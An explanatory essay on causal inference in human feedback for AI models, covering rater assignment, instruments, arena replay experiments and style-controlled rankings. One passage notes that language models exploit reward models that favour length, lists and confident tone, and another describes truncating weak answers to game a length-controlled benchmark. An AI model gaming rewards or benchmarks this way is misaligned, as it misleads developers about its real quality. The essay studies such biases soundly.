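# Natural experiments and instrumental variables in human feedback on AI models

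## How human ratings are collected and what an instrument is

Human feedback on AI models is people's judgments of answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use these judgments to train their models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and public leaderboards use them to rank models. Anyone who judges answers is a rater. An annotator is a rater who is paid to judge assigned items, and an arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote.

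A log of ratings shows which answers people liked, but not why. A low mark may mean that the answer was wrong, or that the rater was tired at the end of a shift. Economists have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly in data on schooling, wages and health. They often look for a natural experiment, a situation in which people or items are assigned to conditions as if at random, though nobody arranged it for research. Some natural experiments supply an instrument, which is a source of as-good-as-random variation that shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. The textbook example is the American draft lottery of the Vietnam years, which pushed some young men into the army by chance. Economists used it to estimate how military service affected later earnings.

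Feedback operations produce a lot of accidental variation, because a person or a program has to decide who rates which item, when, and on what page. Whether any of this variation can serve as an instrument depends on routine details of how the operation runs.

### One item's path

An item begins as a prompt, the text that a user types to a model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe the whole process for a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 items. They took prompts from two large collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different models, out of a set of 17, answer each one. Each item consists of the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation and the two answers.

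Each item then has to be assigned to a rater. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, supplied by two outside firms. Scale AI handled general, scientific and coding items, and Translated handled items in languages other than English. Scientific items went to people with relevant degrees and coding items to people who had worked as software engineers. This routing is sensible but far from random. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, sent every prompt on a controversial, toxic or adversarial topic to one group of annotators with extra training in ethics and safety. If that group gave harsher ratings, nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether the annotators were harsh or the items were bad. Within a single pool, however, assignment can be close to random. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on whether AI agents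 leak private information, each annotator received six items drawn at random from those still waiting.

The order in which annotators see items also depends on the software. For Label Studio, a widely used annotation program, the maker HumanSignal's *Project settings* lists three possible orders: by ID number, at random, or with the items a connected model is least certain about first. Other settings can disturb the chosen order by testing newcomers on items with known answers and pausing those who score badly, passing skipped items to other annotators, and adding annotators when the first ones disagree. So "random order" in a project's description may be true only of the annotators who passed the test and the items nobody skipped. In a rival tool, according to Encord's *Task Queue*, items of equal priority appear in a random order, but every user sees the same one. The fortieth item is then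 the same for everyone, so an analyst who wants to know whether people rate differently by their fortieth item can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the item itself.

Annotators enter their ratings on an on-screen page. A fairly typical one, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), shows the query on top and two reports side by side under the neutral names "Report 1" and "Report 2". Annotators must choose one report and give a short reason, and they can also rate their confidence on a three-step scale. The page in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) also showed annotators retrieved reference notes and a model's analysis of what the user wanted, and they scored each answer alone before comparing the two. Teams revise these pages as the work goes on. During its pilot rounds, *PrivacyAlign*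 added warnings about contradictory entries and a minimum length for written reasons, simplified the instructions, and cut the workload per assignment.

Then the annotator gives a verdict. In the NVIDIA project, annotators chose from seven options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus "neither response is valid", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check claims but could not use AI tools.

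A single verdict may be a less reliable measure of preference than the rating scale suggests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and preferences may be unusually weak on this task, which was to judge how well a model uses its memory of the user. Still, the result fits the argument of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that the usual pipeline treats each verdict as the reading of a stable preference, when some verdicts reflect a firm preference, some a weak one that depends on context, and some none at all. If context partly determines a verdict, then the page the rater sees, the time of day and the previous item may all affect it.

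Researchers clean the verdicts before using them. Wang and colleagues collected three to five verdicts per item, kept the three that agreed best, and threw out items where even those three differed by more than two points. This is reasonable for training a model, but it complicates causal analysis because the filter removes verdicts based on their scores. If tiredness makes annotators erratic, the erratic verdicts are the ones most likely to be missing from the published file.

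What remains goes into training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce. Each answer has an unobserved score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Developers fit a second AI system, the reward model, to predict these scores from the text. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that developers rarely do this just once in production, and instead keep updating the preference data and the reward model. Any irrelevant influence on the ratings can therefore affect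 the model's behaviour, and so the answers that the next annotators see.

### Arenas, and who writes the prompt

On the site LMArena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. Liu and colleagues note that arena rankings and reward models are both based on paired comparisons of this kind.

Under the policy published in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models typically have an equal chance of appearing, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", and the scoring regression reweights the votes to correct for any unequal chances. At least one model in every battle is public, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Votes cast when users choose two named models do not count towards the public ranking. Ranking and training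 are not fully separate here either, because Arena shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models.

For causal questions, the most important difference between an arena and a paid project is who writes the prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates this with medical experts, who ask about niche topics. Their questions lead models to give complex answers full of jargon, which experts also happen to like. Jargon therefore looks popular in a log of their votes, but it may not look popular if the same answers are shown to the general public. If the operator assigned prompts at random, expertise would still affect how people vote but not what they see, and the votes on jargon-heavy answers would come from experts and lay people in proportion to their share of all raters.

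An arena picks the pair of models roughly at random, which makes comparisons between models fairly reliable. But voters choose their own prompts, so comparisons between kinds of answer are unreliable. A paid project tends to reverse this, because the annotator doesn't choose the prompt but specialist routing may send particular items to particular people.

Data from annotators can have the same problem as data from the arena. *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a Business Insider story, describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers improve Anthropic's coding assistant. These annotators write their own prompts and compare code from two models without knowing which version they are judging.

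### What it means for something to cause a rating

Suppose an annotator checks the facts in an answer and then rates it 3 out of 5. To know whether checking lowered the rating, we would have to compare the rating she gave after checking, $Y_i(1)$, with the one she would have given the same item without checking, $Y_i(0)$. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the effect of checking on that item is the difference $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$. We can observe only one of the two ratings. Asking her to rate the item again doesn't help much, because she already knows what she found (and, going by the 68% figure, might change her mind anyway). It is more realistic to estimate the average effect over many items.

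Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the same idea to preference data as a whole. The "treatment" is the prompt together with the two answers, and the outcome is the vote. They show that an analyst can read plain averages as effects if three conditions all hold. First, the recorded vote must be the potential outcome for the texts the person saw. Second, every combination of texts must have some chance of being shown. Third, nothing unobserved can link the texts people see to how they vote. A confounder is something that creates such a link by affecting both the supposed cause and the rating.

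Write $D=1$ for items that annotators checked and $D=0$ for the rest. The plain comparison of average ratings then splits into two parts:

$$E[Y\mid D{=}1]-E[Y\mid D{=}0]=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D{=}1]}_{\text{effect on checked items}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid D{=}1]-E[Y(0)\mid D{=}0]}_{\text{difference that was there anyway}}$$

The last part is the trouble. People check answers that look suspicious, and suspicious-looking answers would get low ratings even if nobody checked them.

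In the NVIDIA dataset, verdicts on general, scientific and coding items cluster around a clear "better" for one side or the other, while verdicts on multilingual items cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgments than Translated's annotators gave, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier. The coding prompts came from the same collection and still drew strong verdicts, which I count as weak evidence for the first explanation.

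Every multilingual item went to Translated and every coding item went to Scale AI, so collecting more ratings in the same way would not separate differences between the two companies' raters from differences between the two kinds of item.

### An invented example: the fact-search panel

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company gives a random half of its annotators a fact-search panel on the rating page. Annotators with the panel check facts on 60% of their items, compared with 20% for those without it, who have to open a search engine themselves. The mean rating on a five-point scale is 3.6 with the panel and 3.8 without it.

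The panel is the instrument, $Z$. Its effect on the supposed cause, checking, is the first stage: 60% minus 20%, or 0.4. Its effect on the outcome by whatever route is the reduced form: 3.6 minus 3.8, or −0.2. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the Wald estimate:

$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z{=}1]-E[Y\mid Z{=}0]}{E[D\mid Z{=}1]-E[D\mid Z{=}0]}=\frac{-0.2}{0.4}=-0.5$$

Checking an item lowers its rating by half a point, on this estimate. The reason for dividing is that the panel changed what happened on only 40% of items. If those items account for the whole drop of 0.2 in the overall mean, each must have dropped by 0.5 on average. (With many instruments, analysts use two-stage least squares, or 2SLS, a regression method that gives the same answer as the ratio in this simple case.)

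It helps to see which items these are. The music-streaming company Spotify runs experiments of the same shape, in which everyone can use a feature but only a random half sees a banner for it, and Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* sorts users into four types. Carried over to the panel, always-takers are items that the annotator would check with or without it, and never-takers are items that she would check in neither case. Compliers are items that she would check only if she had the panel. Defiers are items that she would check only if she did not have it. Monotonicity is the assumption that an instrument pushes every case in the same direction or not at all, which here means that there are no defiers. The 20% that annotators check without the panel are then always-takers, the 40% that they leave unchecked with it are never-takers, and the compliers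 are the remaining 40%. One set of mean ratings that fits all the figures is this:

| Kind of item | Share | Mean rating without panel | Mean rating with panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | 2.6 (checked) | 2.6 (checked) |
| Compliers | 40% | 3.9 (unchecked) | 3.4 (checked) |
| Never-takers | 40% | 4.3 (unchecked) | 4.3 (unchecked) |
| All items | 100% | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Among annotators without the panel, checked items average 2.6 and unchecked ones 4.1, a gap of 1.5 points, three times the size of the Wald estimate. These annotators search only when an answer looks wrong, which probably explains most of the gap. If checking also lowers ratings for the always-takers by half a point, they would have averaged 3.1 unchecked, and the remaining point of the gap would have existed without any checking.

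In the half without the panel, the company can't tell whether any single unchecked item is a complier or a never-taker. It can still calculate the averages in the table by subtraction, because the half with the panel shows never-takers separately.

Random assignment secures only one of the assumptions behind this method, that the two halves were alike at the start. Even that likeness can be lost later if annotators who dislike the panel quit. Researchers can verify the first stage in the data, but it also needs to be large. If the panel had raised checking from 20% to 22%, the ratio would divide by 0.02 and multiply any chance difference in ratings by fifty. Monotonicity is plausible here but not certain, since an annotator used to her own search engine might find the panel clumsy, feel obliged to use it, and check less.

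The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the supposed cause, and it's usually the hardest assumption to defend. The panel might make annotators feel watched, so that they mark more strictly even on items where they never touch it. This is plausible, since a worker in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, had to install monitoring software to take a job producing training data. The panel might also suggest to annotators that the company cares more about accuracy than style. Or an annotator who catches a false claim in one answer might grow suspicious of the next and mark it down without checking. In each case, part of the drop of 0.2 doesn't come from checking the item in question, but the Wald estimate treats the whole drop as an effect of checking, and dividing by 0.4 magnifies the error.

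A bigger sample wouldn't reveal the mistake. Changing the design wouldn't easily fix it either, because, as Spotify points out, a more intrusive encouragement raises use of the feature but is also more likely to change behaviour directly. A large flashing panel would therefore be a poor instrument, even though it would give a strong first stage.

### Using the variation directly, or as an instrument

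The company could also report only the reduced form, which is the panel's effect on ratings (−0.2). That estimate is valid whether the panel works through checking, nerves or a hint about accuracy. It requires that the random assignment be sound and that annotators in one half not influence those in the other, but it doesn't require exclusion or monotonicity. Estimating the effect of checking on ratings also requires exclusion, monotonicity and a reasonably large first stage.

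The right question depends on the decision. If a company wants to know whether ratings from before and after the panel's launch are comparable, it needs only the launch's effect on ratings. To learn whether its annotators reward answers for sounding right, and would like them less after looking into them, it needs to know how checking itself affects ratings.

The same choice comes up when the random variation is in the model instead of the page. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives the example of changing a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see, to promote friendliness. The change makes answers friendlier on average, though not in every case, and the paper treats assignment to one algorithm or another as an instrument for friendliness. This requires the new instructions to affect users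 only through friendliness. If friendlier answers are also longer, a rise in ratings may be due to the length. The direct comparison of the old and new instructions would still be valid, but the estimate of the effect of friendliness would not.

Even when every assumption holds, the Wald estimate applies only to the compliers, so economists call it a local average treatment effect. In the invented case, the half point applies to the 40% of items that annotators check when checking is easy and skip when it's a nuisance. If the company made checks compulsory, the rule would change what happens to the never-takers for annotators who already have the panel. These are the items that looked so sound that nobody checked them. Their ratings might fall by less than half a point, because most of them really are sound, or by more, because an error in a trusted answer is a shock. The panel experiment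 can't provide an estimate for never-takers because none of them were checked.

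## The case for using randomness the operation already produces

The invented company set up the fact-search panel deliberately as an experiment. On one view this was unnecessary, because feedback operations already make random choices for other purposes. An arena gives models similar chances of appearing so that its ranking is fair. A labelling program assigns waiting items at random to spread the work. A server answers some requests with cached answers to save money. A program makes each of these choices, so only the program's inputs can have influenced them.

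Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, turned this observation into a general method. Among cases to which an algorithm gave the same probability of treatment, chance alone decides which ones are treated, so the algorithm's decision can serve as an instrument. If the algorithm uses a hard cutoff instead of a random draw, the method compares cases just on either side of the cutoff. The analyst must know the algorithm well enough to compute the probability for every case. Narita and Yata applied the method to the formula the US government used to give hospitals emergency money during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a plain regression, each extra million dollars was associated with 5.58 more COVID patients per hospital. Once they controlled for each hospital's chance of qualifying, the estimated effect was zero or slightly negative. Similarly, a labelling company that sends 90% of legal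 items to lawyers and a random 10% to generalists can compare the two groups' verdicts on those items, provided it kept a record of the routing rule.

Athey and colleagues go further. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question could have produced a different reply, and they call each exchange a "micro experiment" with one participant. Ordinary logs lack the reply that the user might have received and didn't. Athey and colleagues propose that operators record one such reply per exchange, and how likely it was compared with the one shown. Suppose the two replies were equally likely and one was friendlier. Let $D$ be $+1$ if the user got the friendlier reply and $-1$ if she got the other, and let $Y$ be her rating. For any one user, the expected value of $2DY$ is then

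$$2\left(\tfrac12\,Y(\text{friendlier})-\tfrac12\,Y(\text{less friendly})\right)=Y(\text{friendlier})-Y(\text{less friendly})$$

Averaging $2DY$ over many users, excluding exchanges where the two replies are equally friendly, gives the average effect of receiving the friendlier reply. The analyst doesn't need any information about the users, because the same person could have received either reply. This requires one extra call to the model per exchange, which the operator can make later, in bulk, for a sample of exchanges.

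Supporters of this view can also point out that the logs are large and show raters behaving as they do at work. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that a single French government arena had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) stresses that training labels come from paid annotators in managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors, and not from a laboratory. A study of rested volunteers would miss any distortion those working conditions cause in the raters' verdicts.

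Termignon and colleagues warn that people may send an arena short prompts to test the models rather than to get something done. Arena logs are therefore good evidence of what affects arena votes, but weaker evidence of what people like in everyday use.

### What each source could answer

Four kinds of variation occur in most feedback operations. An analyst can use each to answer one kind of question directly, through the reduced form, and another only by using the variation as an instrument.

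| Source | What it shifts | Question it answers directly | Question it could answer only as an instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator assignment | Who judges the item | How much does the rating depend on who gives it? | Does a favourable first verdict change what later reviewers decide? |
| Queue order | What the annotator saw before, and how long she has been working | Would the same item get a different rating later in the queue? | Does tiredness lower ratings? |
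| Interface rollout | The page on which the rater works | Did the new page change ratings? | Does checking facts change ratings? |
| Model version | The answers that raters see | Do raters prefer the new version's answers? | Do friendlier answers get higher ratings? |

As with the fact-search panel, only the instrumental questions require exclusion, monotonicity and a strong first stage. In the first row, for example, the instrument would be the leniency of the annotator assigned the item by chance. In the third, analysts might pool many small tests of page designs.

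Even the direct questions require some care, because logs mix random and chosen variation. In compar:IA's French data, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) traces 72% of decisive votes (those that pick a winner) to random pairs of models, but 19% to pairs that users selected themselves. Anyone comparing models would have to exclude that 19%. Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) always drew the models itself in its main mode, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that it changed the sampling weights whenever it added or retired models. A model may therefore have received most of its votes in a month when the voters were unusual, so comparisons should use votes from the same period.

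### The replayed answers

The best demonstration so far is *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which studied a cache that the arena compar:IA introduced in March 2026 to save money. The cache kept up to five recent answers for each combination of model and opening prompt, and discarded them if nobody used that combination for 48 hours. When a visitor sent a prompt, the server drew a random number for each of the two answers to decide whether to request a fresh one from the model or look for a stored one to replay.

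A fresh answer appeared on the screen as the model wrote it. The developers wanted replays of stored answers to look the same, so they released the text in about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them. But a bug made the server cut a replay's pause short whenever new text arrived for the answer beside it. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, against 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same set of prompts. As a result, the arena randomly showed people text that appeared either gradually or all at once. Termignon and colleagues, who designed the site, had expected that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

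The public data mark which answers were replays but don't show which other answers could have been. Chen and colleagues used the arena's published code and its logs to identify 11,699 answers that could have been replays because the same model had recently answered the same prompt. Of these, 65% were replays. The share rose from 42% to 74% in early April, apparently because someone changed a setting, so Chen and colleagues compared answers only within the same week.

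They then tested whether the draw was as good as random. It wasn't quite random when they compared cases only within the same week, because some prompts and models had higher replay shares than others. For instance, visitors had chosen the models themselves 5.5 percentage points more often among replays. Within the same model and prompt, that gap fell to 0.3 points, and the hour, the day, the side of the screen and the visitor's experience were all unrelated to the draw. Visitors had chosen the models in 81% of cases, which would spoil a comparison between models but does no harm here because the draw came afterwards. Replays did contain 2.8% more tokens (the word fragments in which models write) and 4.7% more reasoning text. Both differences are small but larger than chance would usually produce.

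The main estimate comes from 1,005 decisive votes by 862 visitors. Let $W_i$ be 1 if the left-hand answer won and 0 if it lost, and let $R_{i\ell}$ and $R_{ir}$ be 1 if the left or right answer was a replay. The regression is

$$W_i=\beta\,(R_{i\ell}-R_{ir})+\alpha+\gamma+\delta+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ allows for the week and for which sides could have been replays, $\gamma$ for the pair of models, $\delta$ for the prompt, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The effect of a replay, $\beta$, is −25.8 percentage points with a standard error of 4.4, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −34 to −17. In the 474 votes that pitted a replay against a fresh answer, the replay won only 22%. Where both sides were eligible for the draw, the estimate is −30.3 points (standard error 5.6).

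Differences in the text can't explain much of this. For 265 stored texts, the data include decisive votes on both the original fresh showing and a later replay. The same text won 57% of those votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Unlike the draw, this comparison isn't random, because the fresh showing comes first, but the typical gap was under an hour. Voters even gave reasons that concerned the content. In the main sample, they were 21.0 percentage points less likely to call a replay complete and 8.0 points more likely to call it incorrect.

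This is strong evidence that presentation affects votes, and nobody had to recruit participants to get it. However, only 6,898 of the 410,016 conversations in the release include an answer that the server could have replayed. Ten prompts account for 62% of the eligible answers, and many are short questions such as the capital of France. The researchers also did not choose the treatment. The developers repaired the server in October 2026, so anyone who now wants to know what speed is too fast will have to arrange a test.

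The lottery can show whether replaying answers changes votes, but it is a poor instrument for anything narrower. A replay simultaneously changes how fast the text arrives, whether it appears gradually, and how easily the reader can follow it. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether voters inferred that less effort had gone into the answer or just found it harder to read. Using the lottery as an instrument for perceived effort would attribute all 26 points to effort.

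They did use an instrument for the effect of waiting. It was congestion at the model's provider, measured by how slowly the same model answered other visitors on the same day, adjusted for answer length. The first stage is strong. Among answers that appeared on screen as they were generated, doubling the wait changed the chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points, so there is no clear sign that voters favored slower answers. But visitors who waited about 2.7 times as long as usual for their first answers were 2.0 points (standard error 1.0) less likely to ask a second question. The exclusion restriction is plausible but imperfect, because answers contained less reasoning text on congested days and a blocked server may also slow the page itself.

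### Who casts a vote

Random draws don't guarantee a fair comparison among the 1,005 votes, because most visitors never vote and some declare a tie. If seeing a replay changes who casts a decisive vote, the voters who saw replays will differ from those who saw fresh answers, even though the two groups of visitors were alike.

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, met the same difficulty in a randomised evaluation of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. He wanted to measure its effect on wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme changed who had a job. He worked out how many extra people the programme had brought into the sample, then removed that many from the top or the bottom of the wage distribution. The two results are the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data. The range between them can be narrow.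 Ninety weeks after random assignment, it ran from 4.2% to 4.3%, although about 54% of people had no recorded wage.

This can be done by hand with the arena's figures. Where only one of the two answers was eligible for the draw, visitors picked a winner 32.2% of the time if that answer was a replay and 29.0% if it was fresh. About a tenth of the decisive votes on replays (3.2 out of 32.2) may therefore come from people who would not have picked a winner if the answer had been fresh. Replays won 20.6% of their votes. Removing the extra votes leaves a win rate of about 12% if they were all wins and about 23% if they were all losses. Fresh answers won 51.7%, so the effect lies between about −40 and −29 points. Chen and colleagues report −39.6 to −28.9, or −52.4 to −20.3 after allowing for sampling error. Their main estimate of −25.8 falls just outside the narrower range because it comes from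 a different sample and compares answers to the same prompt.

These bounds assume that a replay moves everyone's voting in the same direction, which is the monotonicity assumption again. That is mostly believable, since a replay on one side made voters 9.8 points less likely to declare a tie. But a visitor might see a block of text appear at once, think the site was broken, and leave. If many visitors did this, the true effect could lie outside the bounds.

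Counting every eligible answer, whether or not anyone voted, avoids the assumption. On that measure, a replay lowered the answer's win rate by 1.5 percentage points, from 11.2%, and raised its loss rate by 2.3 points, from 11.0%. These effects are small in absolute terms because most conversations end without a vote, but both are several times their standard errors.

Paid annotators usually have to give a verdict, so this kind of selection should be weaker among them. It comes back when they can skip items or quit, or when the company discards verdicts that differ from the rest.

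### Random readers and bundled texts

The replay draw did not change the words, but developers more often want to know which qualities of the words people like. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) argues, optimistically, that datasets from crowdsourcing platforms are in effect randomised experiments. The operator of such a platform assigns texts to annotators at random, so no trait of the reader can affect which text she gets. In ordinary online data, by contrast, people choose what they read. Users of hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model that learns from their ratings may learn that hateful posts are well liked.

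The average rating that a new model's texts would receive can then be calculated from ratings of old texts. If $P^R(X)$ is the probability with which the operator assigned text $X$, and $P^f(X)$ is the probability that the new model writes it, the average is

$$V(f)=E\left[\frac{P^f(X)}{P^R(X)}\,Y\right]$$

Texts that the new model would write more often get more weight. To test whether random assignment mattered in practice, Lin and colleagues reversed every score in a set of ratings of short texts about the Hong Kong protests, as a crude imitation of severe confounding. A training method that relied only on a predictor fitted to the reversed scores then performed much worse, but one that combined this predictor with the original randomised ratings did not. However, GPT-4 rather than human readers judged the results.

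The argument holds only where assignment is random. It fails for a project that sends toxic prompts to specially trained annotators, and for arenas, where people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulate the arena problem with two kinds of user and two kinds of prompt, using one parameter for the probability that a user's prompt matches her aim. At 0.5, the prompt is unrelated to the kind of user and the confounding disappears, but real users presumably ask about what they care about, which would put the probability above 0.5.

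Even perfect random assignment would leave a second difficulty. Suppose annotators give one extra point for a correct answer and ignore length. If 80% of the long answers are correct and only 40% of the short ones, long answers will score 0.4 points higher on average. The long answers do cause the higher scores, but because they are more often correct, not because they are longer.

Researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, while the features that interest them lie inside (*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, 2018). *The Confounder Trap* (2026) points out that everything else in the text may also affect the reader's response. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) give the example of factual errors that tend to come with inflammatory language. An estimate of the errors' effect will include part of the effect of the inflammatory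 language, and a developer won't know which to fix. They distinguish the natural effect of a feature, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it, from the isolated effect, for which the rest of the text must have the same distribution with and without the feature. Randomly assigning texts to readers gives only the natural effect.

Micro experiments have the same limit, which Athey and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimate of the effect of friendliness includes the effects of any changes in length or detail that accompany it. They argue that an operator deciding whether to make the model friendlier needs this combined estimate, since those changes will occur anyway. That seems right for a modest change to the instructions. It is less convincing for reward models, because training can increase one feature without the others that used to accompany it. A developer who interpreted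 the 0.4 points as a preference for length and rewarded length would get longer answers that were no more correct.

### Random templates as an instrument for quality

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to separate quality from surface features with an instrument. His concern is that reward models learn to reward length, bullet points and a confident tone, and that language models then exploit this. The operator would assign response templates at random, constraining the format of an answer independently of its content. With $Z$ for the template, $D$ for the quality of the response and $Y$ for the preference, the effect of quality would be

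$$\hat\tau=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,D)}$$

This requires the template to affect preferences only through quality. Fokoué states the assumption but doesn't test it, and it looks very hard to satisfy because raters see the template. A rater who likes bullet points will prefer an answer that has them even if it is no better. Termignon and colleagues expect voters to favour answers that are longer, more confident or have more emojis, even when the information is equally good. The replay study suggests that presentation can also change how voters judge quality, since they called identical text less complete because of how it arrived.

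The first stage is also a problem. If the template constrains format independently of content, it is unlikely to change the quality of the content much, so the denominator is close to zero. A template that makes the model work through a problem in steps could improve quality, but it would change both the content and the look of the answer.

The error can be large. Suppose a template raises quality by 0.1 points, each point of quality raises the rating by one point, and raters like the layout enough to add another 0.2 points. Ratings then rise by 0.3 points, and dividing by the 0.1-point rise in quality gives an estimated effect of 3, when the true effect is 1.

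Random templates would be more useful without the division. If the operator put the same content into different templates, the plain difference in ratings would measure how much raters reward format, the influence Fokoué wants to remove. This estimate would not require an exclusion restriction or a measure of quality.

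## The case for adjusting for measured features

The most common way to study what raters reward is to count the words, lists and bold phrases in each answer, add these counts to the statistical model of the votes, and read off their coefficients. An operator can do this with logs from years ago, without new raters, even if it never randomised its templates.

The starting point is again the Bradley–Terry model, but an arena gives a score $\beta$ to each AI model instead of each answer. The analyst then adds a term for each measured feature:

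$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_{m(A)}-\beta_{m(B)}+\sum_f\gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a probability, and $m(A)$ is the model that wrote answer A. $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers on feature $f$, usually in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is its coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.174, being one standard deviation higher on that feature multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{0.174}=1.19$. Between two evenly matched models, that answer would win about 54% of the votes.

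People read $\gamma_f$ as the amount by which raters reward the feature, and they rank models by $\beta$, which now excludes the measured features. Arenas call this kind of ranking style control.

The $\beta$ terms are what economists call fixed effects. They account for whatever is the same in all of a model's answers. If one model is accurate and also uses a lot of bold text, its general accuracy can't inflate the coefficient on bold, because that coefficient is estimated from departures from each model's usual use of bold. But fixed effects can't account for anything that changes from answer to answer. If a model writes longer answers on subjects where it is more accurate, that extra accuracy will still inflate the coefficient on length.

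### From an AI judge to the arena

Adjusting for measured features became popular as a way to correct an automatic test. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. This AI judge strongly favored long answers. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They then predicted each win rate with the length difference set to zero, which narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

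They treat length as a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. The choice of model affects the length, and the length affects the verdict. Their adjustment is meant to block that path.

Adjusting for length also opened a loophole. If a developer cuts a model's weak answers down to a few characters and leaves the good ones whole, the bad answers are also the short ones, and the regression attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted one 25.9%. Restraining the length coefficient lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

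"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" reports that adjusting for response length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is the paper's main evidence that the adjustment helps. It is a good argument for using the adjusted ranking as a cheap substitute for human votes, but it can't show whether the human voters were themselves rewarding length for its own sake.

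A few months later the arena's operators applied the same idea to the human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features: length, headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

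LMSYS called the analysis observational and warned about unobserved confounders. For example, on a reasoning question, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. LMSYS planned randomised trials. Arena, as the site is now called, later added a control for sentiment and repeated the warning.

Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, who used the same method on a much smaller arena. Ten AI agents had each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors compared the results in two rounds in October 2026. The coefficients moved a good deal:

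| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes, so some of this is noise. The figure for lists probably isn't, since the 95% intervals in both rounds lie entirely above the 2024 value.

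### Bold text in French

The most thorough recent application is *What Wins a Vote?*, which covers 137,293 decisive French-language votes on 116 models from the arena compar:IA. With five formatting features in the statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text is associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning. In a joint model that adds length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure falls to 11.0%.

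The estimate falls because longer answers also contain more bold text, so the regression splits the association between the two. Headers are a clearer example. They are associated with 22.3% higher odds on their own, but only 9.1% higher odds when the other four formatting features are included. Neither number is the effect of adding headers to an answer. Variety of vocabulary, which is nearly unrelated to length, had the steadiest association besides bold, at 16.8%.

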